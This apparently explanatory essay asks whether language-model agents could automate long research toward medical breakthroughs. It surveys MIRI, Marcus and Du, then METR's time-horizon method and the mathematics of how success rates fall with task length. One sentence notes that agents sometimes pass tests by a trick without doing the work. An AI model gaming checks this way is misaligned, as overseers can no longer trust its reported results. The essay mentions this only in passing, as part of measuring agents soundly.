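# Can language-model agents become reliable enough to automate long engineering projects and scientific research?

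## The claim and its terms

One claim is that current language models cannot produce a major medical breakthrough, no matter how many of them people organise to work together. On this view, a breakthrough would require systems that understand biochemistry deeply and can automate difficult engineering.

The claim conflicts with the forecasts of several heads of AI companies. For instance, Angelo (2026) recounts in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic coined the phrase "the compressed 21st century" for the speed-up he expects in medicine. The claim also matters to people who fear very capable AI, because it bears on whether anyone can get the cures without first building the kind of system they fear.

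### Models, agents and bureaucracies

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then usually train it further to reason step by step, follow instructions and use tools such as a search engine. A call is one run of the model on one input. In any call, the model can use only what training left in its numbers and the text of the input.

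An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through a tool, receives the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it stops. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools and memory and manages the loop. For example, a model that answers a question about a protein becomes an agent when a scaffold lets it search a protein database, write and run a program to analyse what it finds, and try again after an error.

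A bureaucracy of models is a program that splits work among many model calls and then combines or checks their outputs, as an office divides work among clerks. The usage goes back at least to Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021). Suppose someone wants to know which approved drugs might slow a kidney disease. One call lists drugs, several hundred more each read the papers on one drug, others check the resulting summaries for errors, and a last call ranks what is left. The calls usually run the same network with different instructions.

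That kidney search divides easily, because what the papers report about one drug rarely changes how to read the papers about the next. A long-horizon task, by contrast, is connected work that would take a skilled person many hours or more and cannot be cut into independent short pieces. One example is a chemist working out why a promising compound poisons the liver, altering the compound, and then finding that the alteration has ruined its absorption. Reliability covers both how often an agent finishes a task correctly and whether anyone can notice when it has failed. Researchers combine length and success in a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, given as the time a skilled person would need, at which they predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

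### Where the claim appears in print

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has examined a related safety question. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) is a thought experiment about a single international AI project with no time pressure and a mandate to stop at the first warning sign, while all other frontier development is banned. MIRI asks whether such a project could get valuable medicine out of AIs that are "weak and narrow enough to be passively safe", meaning that they lack the ability to do great harm, whatever their aims might be. Its example of a passively safe system is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

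MIRI sketches one way to try. A weak AI extracts only the medical facts from the medical literature and writes them in a special-purpose language. The project then trains a new AI on those facts alone, so that its training data contains nothing about human psychology, computer programming or machine learning. Published papers would be unsuitable for this training because they mention the wider world and carry traces of the people who wrote them. MIRI reasons that every ability a system needs adds to the danger, but some add far more than others, and it guesses that medicine adds less than programming, AI research or predicting individual people. MIRI thinks such a narrow system might find cures for cancer and many disorders of old age before it showed any of the warning signs that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, already showed routinely.

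MIRI writes that an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general, because "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world." It does not expect an attempt to build a narrow medical AI to work in practice, could count on one or two hands the people it would trust to run the project, and advises shutting down frontier development. This position still concedes slightly more than *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which said there was no visible option of everyone retreating to "only solve safe weak problems".

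All of this is a guess, as MIRI says, and no experiment supports it. It also differs from the claim about language models, since MIRI does not discuss bureaucracies of models or argue that existing models are incapable of a breakthrough. The thought experiment does illustrate that a system could be better at medicine than today's language models without being stronger in every respect, and that it might lack most of their knowledge.

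The closest statement of the claim comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. In *F Cancer*, Marcus writes that beating cancer will require changes in how companies develop and test drugs, and also "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. He relies on a remark by David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, whom Angelo also quotes. Ricks finds language models "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry problems because, he says, they learned from human language and not from the language of the natural sciences. Ricks prefers narrow models that each predict one kind of thing. But he estimates that predicting a protein's structure, which machines now do well, is perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem in drug discovery. His experience in the industry gives his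 view some weight. However, in the remarks that Angelo reports, he names no model and no test, and he made them in March 2026, so they are weak evidence about any particular system and even weaker evidence about later ones.

Melissa Du, a research engineer, offers a more technical version in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, which divides the work of discovery between two kinds of program. Language models act as the scientist, reading the literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Simulators are separate models that learn how a physical system behaves directly from measurements. Physicists can often describe a system with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure for a gas, but nobody has found a comparably short list for a living cell, which has roughly ten billion protein molecules whose individual identities matter. Du therefore argues that reasoning over text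 reaches its limits sooner in biology, and that language models alone will not cure cancer.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, lists "arranging them in a big bureaucracy" among the plans he distrusts for getting AIs to solve the problem of controlling AI. Much of his complaint is that officials could not tell a sound plan from an unsound one. He was writing about safety research and did not assess whether many weak models could do biochemistry.

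### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs:

1. A major medical breakthrough needs long chains of dependent work, including findings that are not yet in the literature.
2. Organising many calls to a model cannot supply an understanding that each call lacks.
3. Current language models lack a deep understanding of biochemistry and cannot do difficult engineering unaided.
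4. So a major medical breakthrough needs a different kind of system, or a much stronger one.

The conclusion needs all three premises. Suppose premise 1 is false, and the pieces of some breakthrough are scattered across published papers, each piece short and independent of the others. Then a bureaucracy of clerks who understand very little could collect them, much as in the kidney search. If premise 2 is false, the organisation might be deep even if every individual call is shallow, just as a firm can build an aircraft that none of its employees could design. If premise 3 is false, there is no gap for a new system to fill.

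The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the missing findings can only come from understanding. Medicine has counterexamples, such as Alexander Fleming's observation in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, long before anyone knew how penicillin works. A defender of the argument can answer that the observation was lucky, but that chemists at Oxford then spent years learning to purify penicillin and make enough of it to treat people. That seems a fair answer, but the argument then depends more on doing difficult engineering than on understanding biochemistry, and a system might acquire one of these abilities well before the other.

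### Three readings of "current"

The word "current" in premise 3 can refer to quite different sets of systems, and a result that refutes the claim on one reading may not affect it on another.

| Reading | Systems it covers | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | The models that existed when a given writer made the claim | A breakthrough that those models worked out without help from later ones |
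| Present-day | The public models of December 2026 | A breakthrough that those models worked out, even if the proof in patients comes years afterwards |
| Method | Any system whose core is a language model, of any size and at any date | One breakthrough by any such system, ever |

On the dated reading, Soares, MIRI and Ricks were talking about different models, those of October 2023, September 2025 and March 2026 respectively. This reading is the easiest to defend and the least interesting, because it can be true of one year's models and imply nothing about the next year's. If the claim covers only present-day models, a larger language model released in 2027 could be the "much stronger" system of step 4, and the claim would mean only that current models are not yet strong enough.

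The method reading is the boldest, so it needs the most support. Evidence that today's models fail at something is not enough to establish it. For example, *Foom & Doom 1* observes that existing AIs are nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention, and it forecasts a far more powerful kind of AI that nobody has yet discovered. The observation may well be right, but it concerns existing systems, and a further argument has to show that more training of the same kind would not change it. In the remark about human language, Ricks begins such an argument by blaming the material that models learn from. The obvious reply is that developers can add other material.

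Du's position shows where the boundary of the method is unclear. She allows that a future language model, which she calls GPT-7, might be clever enough to design a working simulation of the human body, although she expects it to depend on algorithms and laboratory data produced by others. If a language model designed the simulator that found a cure, without specialists' help, the language-model method would have sufficed and the method reading would be false. The method reading would still hold if human experts had to build the simulator first. An agent that consults a finished general-purpose tool, such as Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction program AlphaFold, is still doing the research itself, just as a chemist who uses a microscope is still doing the chemistry.

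### Working alone and helping

Nearly everyone who doubts that AI will cure diseases accepts that it will help. Marcus grants in a footnote that it can speed medical research much sooner, through everyday tasks such as paperwork and recruiting trial subjects. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, that narrowly focused AI can help speed up the search for treatments without superintelligence. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will not cure cancer but will be "a critical part of how we cure all disease". The claim concerns what the models can do alone, so a report that AI contributed to a discovery does not count against it.

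"Alone" should mean that the models make the scientific decisions: which biological target to aim at, what molecule to try, which experiment to run next and how to interpret a failed one. People can still set the goal, pay for the work, carry out written protocols and treat the patients. If "alone" also ruled out this physical help, the claim would be true however well language models understood the science. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with laboratory biology. Clinical trials also need human volunteers.

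Some cases will still mix human and model contributions. When a model proposes ten compounds and a biologist picks the one that works, the model's share of the credit depends on how much knowledge the biologist needed to make that choice. A rough test is whether a competent manager with no training in biology could have done the human's part. The record is also confusing because "AI" covers more than language models. Transformer reports that researchers used machine learning in developing Moderna's cancer vaccine, but the first human trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched. AI in the broad sense contributed to the vaccine, but this isn't evidence about language-model agents.

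### What counts as a major medical breakthrough

A major medical breakthrough here means a treatment or preventive that has been shown in people to change the course of a serious disease. A promising hypothesis or molecule does not qualify, because such results so often come to nothing. This standard also matches the one used in medicine. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, from Asimov Press, points out that every successful drug must still show a benefit on an endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures. The outcomes that matter most, such as disability or death, can take years to observe.

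A new antibiotic candidate that clears an infection in mice is not a breakthrough. Du puts the share of drugs that work in mice but fail in human trials at more than 90%, and Mahajan says in *AI After Drug Development* that coming up with candidates is not what holds treatments back. This standard can seem harsh, particularly for antibiotics. Marcus, following the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky, notes that new antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid breeding resistance, so an excellent compound might never reach patients for reasons unrelated to its inventor. The mouse result would still be evidence against premise 3 if an agent designed the compound by its own reasoning and the compound worked as the agent had predicted.

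A repurposed drug that works in a dish is further from meeting the definition, since cells in a dish capture little of what happens in a living body. Yet repurposing should worry a defender of the argument most. Doctors already know a good deal about the safety of an approved drug, and the evidence that it might treat a second disease may be spread across papers that no one has read together. The work takes few steps, and much of it can be split into separate tasks. The definition does not require a new molecule, so a repurposed drug that succeeded in patients would fully meet it and cast serious doubt on premise 1.

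A drug clearly meets the definition if it succeeds in a late-stage trial, treats a serious disease, and has a benefit that patients would notice. Such trials typically assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to receive the drug or not. Success on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in such as the level of a marker in the blood, counts only as far as doctors have good grounds to trust it. The definition does not require a large trial in every case. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, in *AI in Medicine* (2026), proposes that regulators accept smaller studies or validated models where these can resolve the uncertainty in question, and require a randomised human trial where nothing else can. A new drug for a common cancer will usually need something close to the full trial.

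A definition with this bar makes the claim slow to refute. No drug labelled "AI-discovered" had reached the market when Transformer's article appeared, but that is very weak evidence for the claim, because a compound that a language model designed in 2026 would still be in testing several years later, whether or not it was going to work. The premises can be assessed without waiting for results in patients. Premise 1 concerns the first requirement, that an agent can keep a long piece of work going at all when its steps depend on one another.

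## How long a task agents can finish

The best-known evidence on whether agents can sustain such work comes from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that measures the 50% time horizons of leading models. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the results are direct evidence about engineering but only indirect evidence about biochemistry.

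### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, the longest of which would take a person about 30 hours. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without changing what the program does.

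METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and pays bonuses to those who finish and to those who finish faster than the others. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones as the length of the task. If two engineers finish in 40 and 160 minutes, the geometric mean is the square root of 40 × 160, which is 80 minutes. (The ordinary average would be 100.)

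The agent then attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and tools that the people had. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now runs each one six times. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, such as making a program faster, a run succeeds only if it reaches the level that people reached. Reviewers also look for runs where the agent passed by a trick, without doing the work.

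Next comes the curve. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, falls with the human time t according to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% to near 0%. The number β sets how steeply the curve falls. The number h is the time horizon, because when t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is exactly 50%. A standard statistical procedure finds the h and β that best fit the record of successes and failures.

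Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of four tasks, which take people 5, 20, 80 and 320 minutes, and succeeds 8, 5, 4 and 1 times. The curve that best fits all 32 runs gives success rates of 94%, 76%, 42% and 14% at the four lengths. It crosses 50% at about 58 minutes, which is the agent's horizon. The horizon is below 80 minutes, even though the agent succeeded in half its runs at that length, because the poor result at 20 minutes pulls the estimate down. The value of β is about 1.1, so each fourfold increase in task length divides the odds of success by about 4.5.

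To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the tasks and runs, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person, partly because it looks up less and often writes a program in one go. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would have been paid for the same task.

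A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed in about 50% of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, not that it has an even chance at each one. METR then estimated the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's wider data. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. That would happen in only about 60% of cases if each run were independent and had the chance of success that the fitted curve gives for a task of that length. So a good part of the 50% reflects a mixture of tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't,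 and running the agent again after a failure will succeed less often than the figure suggests.

The measure also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or model calls could divide them. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The chemist with the toxic compound is in a similar position. The horizon therefore measures a property that matters for premise 1, though in a different field.

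### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025. GPT-3, from 2020, had failed every task longer than a minute. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days).

Kwa and colleagues also read through failed runs to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by an agent built on a GPT-4 model from late 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of 32 failures had this cause for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks. Still, long tasks with dependent steps require an agent to notice errors and try something else, and the newer agent was much better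 at this.

By the end of 2025 the original tasks were becoming too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates on the enlarged set. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
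|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
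| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks measured. On the enlarged task set, METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 107 to 161 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. METR attributed the difference to the new tasks, which lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. Its estimate for GPT-5, for example, rose by 55%.

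Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the agent was solving nearly every task in the set. In the worked example, if the agent had passed all 32 runs, its horizon could have been ten hours or a thousand, and no fit could have told which. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

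METR published its next results, based on new tasks, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse where the work called for judgement.

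A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but it is within the interval METR gave in January for the period since 2023. The November figure is therefore better read as confirming the faster recent trend than as showing a further acceleration. The 27-hour figure is also close to Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours, although she was forecasting results on the old tasks.

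Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. An agent that finishes connected software tasks of that length half the time does not lose track of what it is doing after a few steps, so the simplest reason to think language models cannot do long dependent work is out of date. What else the result shows depends on what the hours measure.

### How firm the numbers are

The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and estimated the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks in the whole set. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so they provide little evidence about the longer tasks that now matter.

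*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, tested how much this matters. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact, while the reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of people and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Adding uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

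The worked example shows why the two numbers behave so differently. If every engineer had taken twice as long, the agent's horizon would have been 117 minutes instead of 58. But every other model's horizon would have doubled too, so the slope of the trend would have stayed the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger engineers to the harder tasks, and the available data cannot rule this out. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the similar worry that consistently wrong guesses about the long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, according to a list of the method's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026).

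Some corrections would raise the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, but when an engineer gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* goes further and proposes comparing agents with the human success rate instead of a fixed 50%. Kwa and colleagues counted 286 human successes in about 460 attempts, or 62%, on their main group of tasks. METR responds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and Kwa and colleagues did see people give up on tasks that seemed within their ability. That is a fair reason not to treat 62% as the limit of human skill, but leaving out the hours spent on failed attempts still biases the horizons.

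Other critics object to METR's use of a logistic curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes this shape, steady exponential growth follows almost automatically whenever a new model solves one more task. A commenter on that piece replied that many other curves give the same exponential trend. A stronger reply, from Nguyen and Fithian, is that release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the same method would have produced a flat line if models had stopped improving in 2024. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one of a different shape. The two curves gave very similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary that does not explain how a model's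 reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

Nguyen and Fithian found a fault in the curve. They estimated from the data how difficulty for agents rises with the time a task takes humans, and it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fault mainly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now old. But there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks longer than anyone has tested. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different curves for how horizons grow over time fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

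The second complaint in *How to game the METR plot* is that AI developers are actively trying to improve on tasks like METR's, so scores on them may rise faster than ability at work in general. This is harder to answer than the first complaint, and METR largely concedes it. Any task that a program can grade automatically can also be used for training, so a test that does not overstate the models' ability at all would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. A comment on Transformer's website adds that developers also train for the other well-known benchmarks, so agreement between those benchmarks and METR's is not independent confirmation. The 27-hour result still stands for checkable software tasks, but this criticism weakens any inference from it to other tasks.

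### Context, mess and other trades

The people METR times usually have little prior context for a task. To see what difference this makes, Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from METR's software and compared the times of outside contractors with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

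If the same ratio held for the November results, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knew the system well between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. Five problems are far too few to establish the ratio, which presumably varies with how much there is to know. It is likely to be high in drug discovery, where a chemist who has spent three years on one family of compounds knows a great deal about it that nobody has written down. An agent that starts from the project's files would lack that knowledge, as the contractor did.

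METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Few can be ruined by a single mistake, and none requires working with other people. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways real work is often messier. For example, it may be unfamiliar to the person doing it, use a resource that has to be rationed, or take place in changing conditions. On average, 3.2 of the 16 applied to each of their longer tasks, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

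Each additional kind of mess lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length would predict. However, agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between early 2023 and 2025. This suggests that progress was not confined to tidy problems, but the evidence is limited because even the messiest task in the set was tidier than an ordinary piece of research.

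Real work is still harder for agents than their time horizons suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models by Epoch's index. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. This is consistent with a horizon of 27 hours, because passing an automatic test half the time is a much lower bar than doing work that an employer would accept. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

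Time horizons also depend on the field. When METR applied its method outside software, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. The same METR list of limitations puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The same models could do hours of programming at the time, so a horizon in one field is a poor guide to the horizon in another, though these gaps may have narrowed since.

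The measure depends on tasks that take people longer being harder for agents, so in some fields it may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time was a poor predictor of agents' success on a set of video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work. The same could easily be true of laboratory biology. An experiment may take a biologist three weeks because the cells need that long to grow, while the hard part, deciding which experiment to run, took an afternoon. Kwa and colleagues expected agents to have a different time horizon in computational biology, which needs no laboratory, than in software. Measuring a horizon for the bench work that drug discovery also needs would first require separating the time a biologist spends thinking from the time spent waiting.

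## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

An agent that fails at half of 27-hour software tasks would face many pieces of work that long in a drug programme. Whether agents could complete such a programme depends on how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and on how short a task must be for them to succeed nearly every time.

### Error rates that multiply

Suppose a task has T steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins everything. The agent gets the first step right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and the whole task with probability

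(1 − e)^T

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent succeeds at 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and less than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks. To succeed at 99% of hundred-step tasks, it would have to cut its error rate to about 0.01% per step.

Steps are an awkward unit, because people can divide the same task into ten steps or a thousand. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in minutes of human working time instead. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute's worth of work, given that none has happened yet, is the same throughout the task. Success then falls in the way a radioactive substance decays:

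p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Solving the equation for t gives the longest task at which the agent succeeds at any chosen rate p:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

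The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes at 80%, 10 minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's March 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve did, although it has one adjustable number and the logistic has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. That is close to the curve's prediction of 0.32, given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent has to pass, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

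### Why constant hazard fits badly

The constant-hazard law fits later models less well. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.10, less than a third of what constant hazard predicts. The previous model in the series was no closer to the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for it as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculated that the 50% horizon was 3.5 to 6.8 times as long as the 80% horizon for twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All twelve ratios are above the 3.1 that constant hazard predicts.

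Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve flattens to accommodate them. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. A rough correction for them gives 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.17. Each change brings the ratio closer to 0.32 without reaching it.

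Much of the remaining gap probably arises because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a given model. GPT-5, for example, always solved roughly a third of the two-hour tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If an agent with this pattern has even odds on each attempt at the last group, its chance of solving a two-hour task picked at random on the second try is 83% if it solved the task the first time and 17% if it failed.

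Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks in a set have a half-life of 40 hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour. Each task then has a constant hazard, but across the whole set the agent's success rate falls to 80% at 42 minutes and to 50% at 3.9 hours, a ratio of 0.18. Beyond a few hours, nearly all its successes are on tasks with the 40-hour half-life, so its overall success rate falls much more slowly than at first.

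Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve from survival statistics, the Weibull, which adds one number, k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life law. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Every model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. K was no different in newer models than in older ones. Their horizons had grown because the hazard was lower at every length. The people who attempted METR's tasks had a k of about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for three workers with the same 50% horizon.

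| Value of k | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.37 (METR's human testers) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

Dropping the assumption of a constant hazard rate raises the success rate we should expect from agents on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. An agent with a long 50% horizon will fail at short tasks more often than the half-life law suggests.

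The title of Ord's second piece goes slightly further than the data. METR records whether each run succeeded, on tasks of many different lengths, but not how the chance of a fatal error changes during a run. The estimated hourly risk would fall with task length if agents made fewer mistakes as they settled into a task, but also if the risk stayed constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others. The difference matters for anyone planning a single long project, because in the second case getting halfway through does not lower the hourly risk for the rest.

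### The 99% horizon

An 80% success rate is too low for much useful work, and the candidate curves give very different horizons at 99%. For Opus 4.6, constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR's logistic curve, drawn through 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, gives 19 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 7 seconds. The gap can be even wider when the curves are fitted to all the data, where Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible before looking at the data. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

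None of these figures was measured. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A tester would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of one length. METR's January set had only 228 tasks across all lengths, and repeated runs of the same task are far from independent.

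Reliability seems to improve as time horizons lengthen. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, and if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months under constant hazard, or about 40 months under the logistic curve for Opus 4.6. Estimates at 80% are less speculative. If the newest models' 80% horizon is between 0.1 and 0.2 times their 50% horizon, the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported at 50% corresponds to about 2.5 to 5.5 hours at 80%.

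### Three studies of decay

Three papers from 2026 deliberately varied task length, which METR's collection was not designed to do. Most of the models tested were well behind the best of the time, and none was as strong as the leading models of December 2026. The papers are therefore more useful for showing how reliability falls as tasks get longer than for showing the length at which it starts to fall.

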